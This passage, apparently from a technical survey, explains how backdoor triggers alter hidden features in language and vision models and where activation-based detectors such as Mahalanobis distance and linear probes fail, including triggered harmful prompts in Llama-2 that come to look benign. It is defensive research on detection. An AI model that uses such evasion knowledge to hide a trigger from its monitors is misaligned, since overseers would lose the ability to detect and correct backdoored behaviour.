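A large change in the input can also produce a small Mahalanobis distance in the features. Replacing a photograph with a plain black image is a very large change in any l_p norm, but Müller and Hein found that such images often produce short feature vectors and therefore small distances. On one network, the uncorrected detector failed 10 of 17 tests with artificial images, but it passed all 17 after normalisation.

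A trigger may even make an input look more normal. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), harmful prompts with and without a trigger had similar activations in the first layer of Llama-2-7B-chat. In later layers, the activations of the triggered prompts moved towards those of benign prompts, and by layer 31 they were closer in cosine similarity to those of benign prompts than to those of harmful prompts without the trigger. A detector that uses benign prompts as its reference could therefore give a harmful request a lower anomaly score when it contains the trigger.

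Detection also depends on the direction of the change. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a nine-token Latin trigger that makes a model switch from English to French. Linear classifiers trained to recognise the language from the activations still classified it as English through the middle and later layers, because the trigger's signal lay in directions they didn't use. Mahalanobis distance measures change in every direction, but it also includes the random variation in all of them.

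### Patch triggers and distributed triggers

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, measured how triggers change hidden features. At each layer, they subtracted the activations of clean images from those of the same images with a trigger, and averaged the differences to obtain a trigger direction. Removing this direction from the weights of 33 backdoored models reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7 to 6.7 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 percent. The direction therefore helps cause the backdoor's effect.

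The BadNets patch, a static trigger, changes a few pixels by a lot, giving it a small l_0 count and a large l_inf norm, while WaNet's warping changes many pixels slightly. Karayalçin and colleagues found that adding the direction to the summary token began to activate the backdoor in earlier layers for WaNet and two other faint, distributed triggers than for static ones. They suggest that the network can recognise a distributed trigger in each token separately, but must combine information about position to recognise a static one.

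A detector that reads the summary token may therefore miss a patch in a layer where it could already detect a warping, even if the patch is larger in l_inf or l_2. The best layer for detection also varies between language models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that triggered inputs form separate clusters in the final layer but less regular patterns in intermediate ones. Its evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which can't show how large the separation is because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances.

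The trigger directions are also related to adversarial examples. Karayalçin and colleagues perturbed clean images within an l_inf budget of 8/255 and examined those the model then assigned to the attacker's class. For WaNet and BPP, another faint trigger, the resulting changes in the middle layers pointed partly along the trigger direction. For BadNets, the changes resembled the trigger direction only in the final layers, and more weakly, probably because a small l_inf budget is enough to imitate a faint trigger but not a conspicuous patch.
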